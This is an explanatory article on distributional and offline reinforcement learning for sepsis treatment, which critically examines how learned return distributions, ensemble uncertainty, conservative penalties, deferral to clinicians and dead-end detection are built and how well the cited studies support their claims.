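Z(s, a) = r + γ · Z(s′, a∗)

Z is the total future reward, treated as a random quantity, and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. The action a∗ is the one with the highest mean in the next state. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, break a training update into these steps:

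1. Take one recorded hour: the state, the treatment, the reward and the next state.
2. In the next state, find the treatment whose distribution has the highest mean.
3. Move every point z of that distribution to r + γz.
4. The moved points usually fall between the fixed ones, so split the probability of each between its two neighbours, with more going to the nearer one.
5. Adjust the network so that its distribution for the recorded state and treatment comes closer to this target.

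Suppose the doctor started norepinephrine in the recorded hour, so the reward is −0.25. With a discount factor of 0.999 per hour, the point at 14.4 moves to −0.25 + 0.999 × 14.4 = 14.136, which lies between the fixed points 13.68 and 14.4. The point at 14.4 receives (14.136 − 13.68)/0.72, or about 0.63, of the probability, and the point at 13.68 receives the other 0.37. If the next state had a 40% probability at 14.4, the target splits that 40% into about 25% at 14.4 and 15% at 13.68.

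Splitting the probability this way preserves the mean. Rounding 14.136 to the nearest point would instead give 14.4, which would erase the penalty for starting the drug. Rowland and colleagues point out that, with this rounding, they could not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best policy.

For step 5, C51 measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of m · log(m/p) over the 51 points, where m is the target probability and p is the network's. The last hour of a stay has no next state, so the target is 15 or −15, with its probability again split between two neighbouring points.

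The splitting can also widen the distribution a little at each update, which matters more when decisions are hourly. For a patient who is certain to leave intensive care alive in 133 hours, with a constant SOFA score above zero, the true return is a single number, about 10. Applying the C51 update backwards through those 133 hours gives the right mean but a standard deviation of about 1.7. The splitting causes all of this spread, which shrinks as discharge approaches even if the patient's prospects never change.

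### Reading a distribution as risk

Nanayakkara and colleagues divide patient states into higher and lower risk at an expected value of 5, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. If the final reward came immediately and were the only reward, a value of 5 would mean a one-in-three chance of death, the same as Patient D's.

In that simple case, though, the distribution would be redundant. When only two returns are possible, the mean already determines how likely each one is. Patient C could not even exist under the Pittsburgh rewards, because every survivor gets 15 whatever the state of their kidneys. Survivors' returns differ mostly because of how long they stay and how their SOFA scores change. The death probability that corresponds to a value of 5 therefore depends on time as well:

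| Situation of a patient with a value of 5 | Chance of death |
|---|---|
| Outcome comes immediately | 33% |
| Average stays (133 hours for survivors, 229 for others), discounting only | 32% |
| Average stays, with a constant SOFA score above zero | 19% |
| Either outcome comes in 30 days, discounting only | 16% |
| Survival in 12 days, with a constant SOFA score above zero | 0% |

*Calculated from the study's rewards and discount factor.*

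Discounting alone changes a patient's value little over an average stay, because it shrinks both the loss from death and the gain from survival. Over 30 days, it halves the value. The hourly SOFA penalty has a larger effect than its size suggests. A patient who is certain to survive after 12 more days of stable organ failure can have the same value as one with a one-in-three chance of dying within the hour.

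The distribution does help here, because it has a single hump around 5 for the first patient and two peaks, near 15 and −15, for the second. The total probability on the negative points estimates the risk of death better than the mean does. This works for patients with less than about 20 days to go. Beyond that, the return can be negative even for a patient who is certain to survive.

That sum is still not a calibrated risk. It assumes that the patient will receive the program's preferred treatment in every later hour, regardless of what clinicians would do. The training also exaggerates the risk of death. Survivors outnumber the patients who died by nine to one, but Nanayakkara and colleagues weighted the sampling so that a batch of 100 recorded hours contains, on average, one survival and one death. If one in ten recorded hours from some state ended in death and the rest in discharge, the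 network would learn a risk of about 50% from this weighting instead of 10%. The researchers acknowledge that the weighting introduces bias, but say it made the distributions agree better with clinical knowledge about risky states. That may justify using the weighting to rank patients by risk, but not to tell a family the probability of death.

### Quantiles and worst cases

C51's fixed range of returns can be too narrow. A patient whose SOFA score stays constant above zero and who dies after more than 15 days has a return below −18, which C51 can only record as −18. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that later methods turned to quantiles because C51 needs a large number of points and its range must be reset for each reward scale.

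Quantile methods fix the probabilities and learn the returns. With ten quantiles, the network outputs ten returns, each representing a tenth of the probability. For a patient with a 30% risk of death, about three should be near −15 and seven near the returns typical of survivors. In an *implicit quantile network*, the probability level is an input, so a researcher can request any quantile without choosing the number of quantiles in advance.

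A quantile can also summarise how bad the bad cases are. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use two such measures. The *value at risk* at level α is the α-quantile of the return. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose a patient has a choice of two treatments, each with ten equally likely returns:

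| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely returns | −15, then 12 nine times | 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10 |
| Mean | 9.3 | 8 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −15 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −1.5 | 6 |

A program that maximises the mean chooses Treatment 1, under which one patient in ten dies. A program that maximises CVaR at either level chooses Treatment 2, under which every patient survives but has a longer stay. With these rewards, many people would also choose Treatment 2.

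The level α needs to be chosen carefully when the outcomes are survival and death. If the only returns are 15 and −15, CVaR at 10% is −15 for every patient whose risk of death is 10% or more, so it is the same for a 10% risk as for a 60% risk. The Pittsburgh program avoids this problem by scoring a treatment's outcomes by their mean alone, but the mean gives no extra weight to the worst outcomes. Nanayakkara and colleagues list risk-averse learning as future work.

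### What the mathematics guarantees

Rowland and colleagues proved that C51-style updates converge to a single set of distributions if the treatment policy is fixed and the program stores a separate distribution for every state and action. When the program also searches for the best policy, their proof requires that only one policy be best.

The trouble arises when treatments tie. Suppose two treatments have the same mean but one has a much wider spread. A tiny change in the estimates can switch the choice in step 2 from one to the other, which also changes the distribution passed back to the previous hour. The distribution's shape may therefore never settle, even though its mean barely changes. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, note this weakness in existing methods and present an algorithm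 that avoids it by settling on one particular optimal policy. In one version, that policy chooses at random among all the equally good actions. The convergence proof in *ADDQ* (2025), for a variant of categorical learning, again assumes a single best policy and so does not cover ties.

Nanayakkara and colleagues found that the nine treatments have similar values in less severely ill patients, because the next hour's decision can usually correct a mistake. For these patients, the shape of the learned distribution may depend on which treatment happened to receive a slightly higher estimated value in training.

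Convergence also does not guarantee that the learned distribution is accurate. One measure of its error is the squared Cramér distance, which adds up the squared gap between the learned and true cumulative probability curves over the whole range. For a fixed policy, Rowland and colleagues show that this squared distance is at most the spacing between points divided by 1 − γ. With the Pittsburgh settings, that limit is 0.72/0.001 = 720, but the squared distance can never exceed 36 on a range 36 units wide. The bound therefore gives no information about the error at this discount factor, although the actual error may be modest.

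Later work has narrowed some of the remaining gaps. The 2018 proofs used a simpler update than C51's Kullback–Leibler step. *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kastner, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for a modified version of that step. *A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) considers a fixed policy and replaces the table of states with linear functions. None of these results covers the Pittsburgh setting, where a deep neural network searches for the best policy using a fixed set of records.

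### Does it lead to better decisions?

As a second reason for choosing a distributional method, Nanayakkara and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi in which such methods did better at offline learning. It is less clear why they would do better, since the program still picks the treatment with the highest mean. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits of Being Categorical Distributional*, write that the theoretical advantages "remain elusive" and suggest that matching a whole distribution usefully constrains training. *How Does Return Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?* (2022) attributes the benefit to a smoother loss function, which keeps training stable. On either account, predicting the distribution could improve the mean even if no one used the distribution itself.

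The most informative comparison on sepsis data comes from Killian and colleagues. They used the records of 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV to train programs that flag patients at risk of reaching a point where death is unavoidable. They tested ordinary and distributional value learning, each with and without a *conservative penalty*, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the records. The table shows how well each version separated patients who died from survivors, as the area under the ROC curve:

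| | Ordinary values | Distributional |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Conservative penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

The distributional method adds 0.111 without the penalty but only 0.022 with it, so most of its benefit seems to overlap with that of the penalty, a simpler safeguard against overestimation. The distributional versions also used CVaR instead of the mean, so part of the gain may come from a more cautious alarm. The experiment measures how well a program detects danger, not whether it chooses better treatments.

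*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a more recent clinical system trained to recommend hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. It also combines conservative learning with an implicit quantile network. The reward is highest, at 0.2, when blood glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL, and drops to −1 when glucose is below 70 or at least 220. Large doses carry a small extra penalty. The discount factor is 0.67 per hour, so the planning horizon is only about three hours. Glucose readings soon show the effect of insulin, which makes this an easier learning problem than predicting survival days in advance.

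In 920 test patients from the same hospital, the estimated return was 0.0 for GLUCOSE and −1.29 for the clinicians. This gap is biased in GLUCOSE's favour, because the team had trained 200 models and picked the one that did best on these patients. The gap was smaller in 649 patients from other hospitals, where the estimated return was −0.63 for GLUCOSE and −1.02 for the clinicians. Two endocrinologists worked out their own doses for 20 patients from the full records. GLUCOSE's doses differed from theirs by an average of 0.90 units an hour in the first hospital and 1.90 elsewhere, while the doses patients had actually received differed by 1.97 and 2.24. Two other specialists, who did not know which doses came from GLUCOSE, rated its recommendations as comparable to or better than those of eight clinicians.

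These results are encouraging for the system as a whole, but they do not show that the distributions were responsible. Desman and colleagues compare GLUCOSE with clinicians, but not with the same conservative method trained on ordinary values. Killian and colleagues found a small difference between the distributional and ordinary versions of their method once both had the penalty, so GLUCOSE might have done nearly as well without distributions.

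### Chance and ignorance

A return distribution describes chance according to the learned model, so if the model is wrong, the distribution can be both narrow and wrong. Suppose the records contain only one patient in some unusual state, who received a large dose of vasopressor and soon left intensive care alive. A network that fits this record closely will put nearly all the probability for that dose near a return of 15, making the dose look safe even though the evidence comes from one patient.

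In the Pittsburgh study, Nanayakkara and colleagues stopped training after two passes through the data because longer training produced results that made less clinical sense. For one patient who died, a network trained for seven passes on the same data gave far too optimistic values a few hours before death. A single network's distribution does not reveal this kind of error, so the researchers estimate model uncertainty separately, by training many networks on different samples of patients and measuring how much their estimates differ.

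Some of the spread in a distribution can come from missing information about the patient rather than chance. Patients A and B, described earlier, had the same blood pressure, but A had twice the cardiac output. If nothing else in the state distinguishes them, the network can only learn a mixture of their outcomes, perhaps with one peak for recovery and another for death. More records of the same kind would not remove either peak, but a single ultrasound measurement of stroke volume might remove one.

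## How is the model's own uncertainty measured, and how does it change the recommended treatment?

Nanayakkara and colleagues train copies of their network on different samples of patients and measure model uncertainty by how much the copies' predictions disagree. The copies should disagree more when the records contain few patients similar to the one being treated, because one or two patients can then change a copy's prediction. In making the final recommendation, they penalize treatments on which the copies disagree.

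### Measuring the disagreement

Statisticians call this kind of resampling bootstrapping. The researchers draw 25 samples, each much smaller than the full training set, and train one distributional network on each. For a given patient and treatment, every copy outputs its own probabilities for the 51 possible returns. The model uncertainty, u, is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of these distributions from the ensemble's:

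u(s, a) = (1/25) · Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here pᵢ is the distribution from copy i and p̄ is the average of all 25. If every copy outputs the same distribution, u is zero, however wide that distribution is. For example, if every copy gives a patient an even chance of dying, there is no model uncertainty about that patient.

The size of u depends partly on how many patients each copy was trained on. According to the appendix by Nanayakkara and colleagues, most copies were trained on as little as 40% of the patients (65 to 80% for the 20 copies used for the vasopressor results), and copies trained on smaller samples tend to disagree more. So u can rank treatments from more to less certain, but a value of 0.3 means little by itself.

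KL divergence also doesn't account for how far apart two predictions are. If there are only two copies, and one puts all its probability on a return of 13.68 and the other on 14.4, the next point up, then u is 0.69, although the gap corresponds to only about two percentage points of mortality. u would still be 0.69 if one copy put all its probability on death and the other on survival.

### Where the copies disagree

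The appendix gives the mean uncertainty for each treatment, separately for patients used in training and for validation patients, whom the networks had not seen:

| Treatment | Died, training | Died, validation | Survived, training | Survived, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.362 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Fluid up to 500 mL | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Low-dose vasopressor | 0.155 | 0.307 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
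| Low-dose vasopressor and fluid up to 500 mL | 0.145 | 0.268 | 0.082 | 0.085 |

When evaluating the option of no treatment, the copies of the model disagreed roughly four times as much for validation patients who died as for those who survived. The disagreement grew as death approached and shrank as discharge approached. Nanayakkara and colleagues also estimated how common each patient state was in the data and found higher uncertainty for rarer states, as a measure of the model's ignorance should show.

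The figures for training and validation patients are nearly the same among survivors, but among patients who died, the validation figures are about twice the training figures. The copies seem to have partly memorised the deaths in their own samples, and what they learned carried over poorly to new patients. The validation figures are therefore the relevant ones, since every patient the system might advise on would be new.

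The researchers measure outcome uncertainty by the entropy of the value distributions, which is high when the probability is spread over many returns. In patients who died, entropy fell sharply towards death while model uncertainty rose. An invented example with two copies and only two outcomes, death and survival, shows how this can happen:

| | Risk of death, copy 1 | Risk of death, copy 2 | Average entropy | Model uncertainty |
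|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days before death | 45% | 55% | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| Last hours before death | 99% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.143 |
| Shortly before discharge | 1% | 2% | 0.08 | 0.001 |

Two days before death, the outcome is still open, so both copies predict roughly even odds. In the last hours the outcome is more certain, and the distributions narrow on average. Model uncertainty rises, however, which the researchers attribute to states near death being uncommon in the records and patients reaching them in many different ways. A copy trained on similar deaths may predict the outcome with near certainty, while another does not. Both kinds of uncertainty fall for patients about to leave intensive care, because these patients resemble one another.

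Vasopressor treatments had lower model uncertainty on average than other treatments but higher entropy. The copies of the model made more similar predictions for vasopressors, although the outcomes they predicted were more variable.

### The preference score

The program combines the learned values, clinicians' habits and model uncertainty in a preference score, and recommends the treatment with the highest one:

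score(s, a) = β · softmax(Q)(s, a) + (1 − β) · G(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

The softmax raises e to the power of each treatment's value and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. G is the probability that a clinician would choose the treatment in this state, estimated by a separate network trained to predict what clinicians did (behaviour cloning). The program picks the treatment with the highest value when β is 1 and λ is 0, and copies the clinicians when both are 0.

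Take an invented patient with three possible treatments. The uncertainties are close to the averages for validation patients who died, and λ is 0.25:

| | No treatment | Vasopressor | Vasopressor and fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, Q | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Softmax of Q | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Clinician probability, G | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Model uncertainty, u | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Score at β = 0.8 | 0.09 | **0.43** | 0.24 |
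| Score at β = 0.2 | **0.41** | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The program recommends the vasopressor at β = 0.8 and no treatment at β = 0.2. The recommendation switches at a β of about 0.40.

The uncertainty term has very little effect. Without it, the switch would come at 0.41. To change which treatment scores highest, λ would have to exceed 3.4 at β = 0.2 and 5 at β = 0.8. The score only compares treatments for the same patient, so a penalty that applies equally to all of them cancels out. Model uncertainty rises for every treatment as a patient nears death, but the averages for validation patients who died differ by at most 0.09 between treatments. At λ = 0.25, that changes a score by about 0.02. Differences in individual patients may be larger, but even when the model's copies disagree about every treatment for a patient, the method still recommends one.

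The penalty's small remaining effect is, surprisingly, to favour intervention, because giving no treatment had the highest average uncertainty among the validation patients who died.

Clinicians' habits influence the recommendation more in patients who are less ill. In these patients, the nine treatments have similar values, so the softmax gives each about 0.11. Suppose clinicians choose no treatment 90% of the time and some other treatment 5% of the time. Even at β = 0.8, and ignoring uncertainty, the other treatment would need a value about 1.2 points above all the rest to be recommended. That equals four percentage points of mortality, which is a lot for one hour's decision in a stable patient. In the sickest patients, the values differ more and can outweigh clinicians' habits.

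### Who should set β and λ?

Nanayakkara and colleagues let users choose β and λ to reflect their expertise and their confidence in the system. The heat maps in the appendix use β = 0.8 and λ = 0.25, but the researchers don't show that these values lead to better care than others.

If the doctor at the bedside chooses β, the program's advice may add nothing. In the example, a doctor who is inclined to wait can lower β until the program recommends waiting. It would be safer for a hospital or a trial team to fix the settings in advance, perhaps with different ones for different groups of patients. To choose β well, they would need to know how often the learned values lead to better outcomes than clinicians' usual choices, which they could establish only by treating patients under both. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the evidence required should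 rise with how immediate and irreversible an action is. By that standard, a high β needs much stronger support for a patient in shock than for a small change of fluid in a stable patient.

Existing records could be more helpful for choosing λ. Researchers could train the copies to predict outcomes under the clinicians' own treatment, then check whether the predictions are worse where the copies disagree, using patients left out of training. A penalty for disagreement is justified only if they are.

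### Showing the uncertainty to clinicians

Two other groups published uncertainty estimates for sepsis policies in 2021, and both wanted clinicians to see them. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, sorted patients from MIMIC-III into 200 states with 30 possible treatments. A table of 6,000 values takes minutes to learn, so they could run 100 bootstraps. Their program shows which doses it accepts, which it rejects and which are missing from the data, rather than recommending only one. It rejects a treatment whose value is significantly below that of the best one, at 99% confidence. When the estimates are uncertain, more treatments stay on the accepted list, which gives the doctor more choice.

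The program rejected 69.9% of the treatments clinicians had given, but this share depends partly on how many bootstraps the researchers ran. The test treats the 100 bootstrap values as 100 independent observations. Running 1,000 bootstraps would therefore make much smaller differences count as significant, even though it would add no patients.

Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty by formula. Their network predicts quantiles of the return, yᵢ, and they consider many plausible versions of its parameters, θ:

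model uncertainty = average over i of [ variance over θ of yᵢ ]

outcome uncertainty = variance over i of [ average over θ of yᵢ ]

If two versions of the model both predict −15 (death) for half of patients and 15 (survival) for the rest, model uncertainty is 0 and outcome uncertainty is 225. If one version predicts certain death and the other certain survival, model uncertainty is 225 and outcome uncertainty is 0. Unlike KL divergence, this measure accounts for the distance between predicted values. If the two versions predicted 13.68 and 14.4 with certainty, model uncertainty would be only 0.13.

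The team first tested the method on small artificial grids. Hiding most of the data about one square raised model uncertainty there, and adding a random wind beside a cliff raised outcome uncertainty where the wind mattered most. In a sepsis model with 752 states and 25 treatments, model uncertainty was highest in rarely visited states.

Festor and colleagues propose watching the patient closely when outcome uncertainty is high but model uncertainty is low, and giving the recommendation little weight when model uncertainty is high. This seems a better use of the information than a subtraction that mostly cancels out. They also suggest that clinicians could concentrate on patients with high uncertainty and leave the others "under the care" of the program. That is much riskier, because a recommendation with low uncertainty can still be wrong.

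### Building caution into training

The preference score leaves the learned values as they are and corrects the choice afterwards. *Conservative Q-learning* changes the values themselves. During training it adds a penalty for each recorded hour:

penalty = log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The sum runs over all treatments a′, and a is the one the clinician gave. Reducing the penalty lowers the values of treatments in general but raises the value of the recorded one. Averaged over the clinicians' choices, it lowers each value in proportion to softmax(Q) − G, the same two quantities that appear in the preference score. For the invented patient, this difference is 0.57 − 0.25 = 0.32 for the vasopressor, so its value goes down, and 0.08 − 0.60 = −0.52 for giving no treatment, so that value goes up. A vasopressor can still end up with the highest value, but only if the recorded outcomes support it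 strongly enough to outweigh the penalty's effect.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* by Wanjari (2026) replaces the ensemble with a simpler measure of unfamiliarity, the average distance from a recorded state and treatment to the ten nearest others. The closest 30% of cases carry no penalty, and for the rest the reward falls as the distance grows. The program computes these penalties once before training, so it doesn't need dozens of networks. On MIMIC-III, its choices matched clinicians' last few decisions in 86% of cases, compared with 75% for the same method without the penalty. Over whole stays, it agreed with clinicians slightly less often than the unpenalized method (64% against 69%). Neither comparison measures patient outcomes.

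Caution about each treatment may not be enough, because a series of ordinary treatments can lead to a combination of measurements that no recorded patient had. The program then has no direct evidence for its recommendations. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, add a "guardian", a classifier that predicts whether a patient state and treatment together lie within the range of the records. They simulate patients with a model learned from the data and search for the policy with the best reward, subject to a limit on how often it leaves that range. They also add limits for oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

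| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79% | 4.9% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 91% | 5.5% |
| Simulation-based, with safety limits | about 0% | not available |
| Simulation-based, with safety limits and guardian | 55% | 1.4% |

The guardian clearly matters when a policy learns from simulated patients, because without it the policy moved so far from the records that it almost never agreed with a clinician. The mortality estimates are much weaker evidence. A fall from 6.3% to 1.4% would be larger than any known effect of adjusting fluids and vasopressors, and it was estimated from recorded data because no patients were treated under the policy. The reward is also the inverse of the SOFA score, which rises when a doctor starts a vasopressor, so starting one lowers the reward. Yan and colleagues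 argue that conservative Q-learning can only imitate clinicians, but in their own results it has a lower estimated mortality than clinicians do.

Their mathematical guarantee, as printed, would need only 16 records for 99% confidence at a tolerance of one percentage point, in a problem with 13 patient measurements and two doses. The formula probably has a misplaced square. The standard inequality of this type would require about 23,000 records, which the MIMIC-III data could supply. The experiments also use a simpler classifier than the one in the proof. The theorem is about staying close to what clinicians did and does not establish whether those treatments worked.

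*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies value-guided selection to sepsis policies based on language models. Any program that selects by learned values could also start from a shortlist of treatments that clinicians give. Under the Pittsburgh score, a treatment that clinicians never give can still rank first if β is high. The shortlist would exclude that treatment, but it would also exclude any improvement that lies outside current practice.

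### When all the copies are wrong

All these safeguards are designed to detect treatments or patients that are rare in the records. They offer little protection if the records are misleading about common ones. Liu and colleagues point out that bootstrapping cannot reveal a bias in the training data, because every sample contains the same bias.

Suppose 40% of patients given a vasopressor died, compared with 20% of patients with similar records who did not get one. Two hypothetical explanations fit this data equally well. In the first, the two groups were equally ill and the drug doubled the risk of death. In the second, doctors could see that some patients were sicker in ways that were not recorded, and they gave the drug mostly to those patients. Sicker patients made up 80% of the treated group and 20% of the untreated group. The drug lowered the risk of death from 60% to 48% in sicker patients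 and from 10% to 8% in the others.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among treated patients in the records | 40% | 40% |
| Deaths among untreated patients in the records | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if every patient got the drug | 40% | 28% |
| Deaths if no patient got the drug | 20% | 35% |

With enough patients, every copy would learn the same 40% and 20%, so u would be close to zero. In World 2, every copy would then recommend withholding a drug that saves lives, and adding more records would not correct the error.

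Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, treat uncertainty from hidden confounders as a third kind, which they call *delphic*. They train several models that each assume a different hidden factor but fit the records. They then measure the variance in the models' value estimates for a treatment and subtract it from the learning target in conservative Q-learning. In a sepsis simulation where only the simulated doctor knew whether a patient had diabetes, delphic uncertainty did not shrink with more data. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effects the hidden diabetes confounded.

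Pace and colleagues also used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays and hid 14 facts, such as age and diagnosis, from the programs. The estimated score of conservative Q-learning fell from 68.2 to 59.3, while that of the delphic version fell from 67.6 to 62.2. The extra penalty therefore recovers part of the loss, but only when the hidden facts matter. Pace and colleagues could use the facts they had hidden to score the policies. When facts are really missing from the records, nobody can check whether the set of imagined worlds includes the true one.

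### Leaving the decision to a clinician

The Pittsburgh score always gives a recommendation, even if the copies' estimates differ for all nine treatments. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a program decline to choose. A program that declines receives the average of the rewards for treating and not treating, plus a small bonus p. Choosing one of the two options therefore earns a higher expected reward only if the estimated difference between them is more than 2p. The method covers single decisions, but the idea would suit stable sepsis patients, for whom the nine treatments have almost equal values.

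Another approach, conformal calibration, uses cases kept out of training to choose a threshold with a known error rate, provided that future cases resemble the held-out ones. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) uses it to control the overall rate of unsafe decisions, and *UNIQ* (2026) uses it to adjust how conservative an offline learner is. However, a program could meet its target across all patients and still fail often in a small group, such as the one in ten patients in the Pittsburgh data who died.

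Deferring one decision also affects the next. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, have the program compare handing over now with waiting one more step. It samples many plausible models of how patients respond and hands over if

P(value of following the program now < value of the clinician deciding now − c) > τ

Here c is the penalty for using a clinician's time and τ is the accepted probability of a worse result. Both values take later handovers into account, so the program can call for help before the patient deteriorates. Joshi and colleagues want experts in the field to set c, and suggest a lower c in critical care, which leads to more handovers. In a diabetes simulator, the program alone scored 13.2, a simulated clinician alone scored 34.2, and the two together scored 36.9, with the clinician deciding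 40% of the time.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data and HIV records but not on sepsis, where comparing the program with clinicians would be harder. The program would have to estimate clinicians' performance from records, using only the information available to it. Liu and colleagues warn that this misrepresents clinicians who know more about the patient than the records show. Such clinicians may get better results than the program even when their estimated value is lower, so a program that relied on the estimate would hand over to them too rarely.

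## Do the states that the models mark as high-risk match clinical knowledge?

A program can call for a clinician in time only if its estimates show which patients are in danger. Nanayakkara and colleagues report that their program consistently identifies high-risk states that lead to death and that its policies are consistent with clinical knowledge. They add that patients in those states could potentially benefit from more frequent vasopressors. These are three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

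| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The program's values pick out patients who are likely to die | Detection and false-alarm rates in new patients, compared with those of a simple severity score |
| They do so for reasons clinicians accept | Judgements by independent clinicians who do not know the outcome, against criteria fixed before training |
| A different treatment would change the outcome | A randomised trial, or records in which nothing unrecorded influenced both treatment and outcome |

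The Pittsburgh study provides some evidence for the first two claims. On the third, it calls for clinical verification and does not claim that its policy would lead to better outcomes than clinicians achieve.

### The Pittsburgh values before death and discharge

Nanayakkara and colleagues averaged the return distributions of validation patients at 48, 24 and 1 hours before death or discharge. Among patients who died, the average distribution already had two peaks 48 hours before death, one for death and one for survival. As death approached, probability moved towards the death peak. Among survivors, most of the probability lay near the top of the range of returns at all three times, and the distributions hardly differed between the nine treatments. The network receives only the patient's current state, so it could not have used the outcome.

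This is reasonable evidence that the values carry information about who will die. But averaging across patients can hide errors about individuals. Suppose that 48 hours before death the network rates half of the dying patients as almost certain to die and the other half as almost certain to survive. The average distribution then has two peaks, although each patient's own distribution has only one and the network is confidently wrong about half of them. The averages also do not show how many survivors looked just as ill at some point in their stay. The study gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any threshold.

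The study counted states with an expected value of 5 or above as lower-risk, and 89% of states met that threshold. The average lengths of stay in the appendix by Nanayakkara and colleagues imply that about 16% of all recorded hours belong to patients who died. So even if every state below 5 came from one of these patients, about a third of their hours would still count as lower-risk. This need not be a mistake, since someone who dies in the second week may have been in little danger on the first day. But a value of 5 or above is only weak evidence that a patient will survive.

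States valued below 5 tended to have low systolic blood pressure and high SOFA scores, which doctors would also consider dangerous. The researchers say any reasonable threshold gives similar results. But almost any working predictor of death would show this pattern, so the result mainly rules out a badly broken network.

About 25 hours after one survivor was admitted, the patient's SOFA score rose and blood pressure fell, and the network's expected values dropped too. The values recovered when the patient improved. They therefore reflected changes in this patient's condition, not just fixed traits such as age, though the researchers show this for only one survivor.

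### Which measurements move the values?

When Nanayakkara and colleagues shuffled each input in turn, these ten moved the action values most:

| Input | Importance |
|---|---|
| Consciousness (the brain part of SOFA) | 0.664 |
| Blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble | 0.462 |
| Total SOFA score | 0.418 |
| Heart rate | 0.363 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.264 |
| One component of the laboratory history | 0.254 |
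| Inferred vascular resistance | 0.227 |
| Inferred stroke volume | 0.225 |
| Mean blood pressure | 0.225 |
| Anion gap, a sign of acid in the blood | 0.214 |

A doctor would expect most of the features on this list. Systolic pressure is missing, although the researchers give it as an example of a feature of risky states. The network may still use it. Mean pressure, resistance and stroke volume carry much of the same information, so when the researchers shuffle one of these four features, the network can still estimate blood pressure well from the others.

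The ranking is weak evidence of how the network uses each input, because it measures how far the values move when an input is shuffled but not in which direction. A network that treated coma as a good sign could get the same score for consciousness. The shuffling also seems to happen within each patient's stay. If so, age and sex would score zero however much they matter, because they never change during a stay.

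Even a sensible input can influence a model for the wrong reason. The consciousness score, for example, falls with sedation as well as with brain failure. A doctor at the bedside knows which is the cause, but the 41 numbers in the Pittsburgh state do not include sedation. The laboratory component is a number from inside a neural network and has no clinical meaning that a doctor could check.

### Looking for dead-ends

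*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) argues that hospital records contain too little variety to show which treatment is best, but may be enough to show which treatments to avoid. It defines a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, and a *rescue* state as one from which some course of treatment is certain to lead to recovery.

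They train two value networks. In the first, death earns −1 and everything else 0. In the second, recovery earns +1 and everything else 0. They use no discounting and no SOFA rewards, so a long stay does not lower a patient's value as it does in the Pittsburgh program. If the networks learned perfectly, their outputs would be probabilities:

−Q_D(s, a) = the lowest achievable risk of death after treatment a in state s

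Q_R(s, a) = the highest achievable chance of recovery after treatment a in state s

Suppose a treatment leads to a dead-end half the time, and otherwise to a state in which the best care leaves a 10% risk of death. Then −Q_D is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy avoids dead-ends in proportion to their risk if it chooses each treatment with a probability of at most 1 + Q_D, which is 45% here. The proof assumes that the Q_D values are correct, or that their errors meet conditions that a neural network may not satisfy.

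The second network is a check on errors in the first. If both networks estimated values perfectly, the second would be redundant, because every patient either dies or recovers and Q_R would equal 1 + Q_D.

The team first tried the method on a small grid in which one zone moves the player towards death whatever move it makes. The learned values there were close to −1, and thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most of the zone from the rest of the grid. With patients, nobody knows in advance which states are like that zone. The researchers raise a red flag when a patient's estimated risk of death is at least 25% and the estimated chance of recovery is at most 75%. They raise a yellow flag at 15% and 85%.

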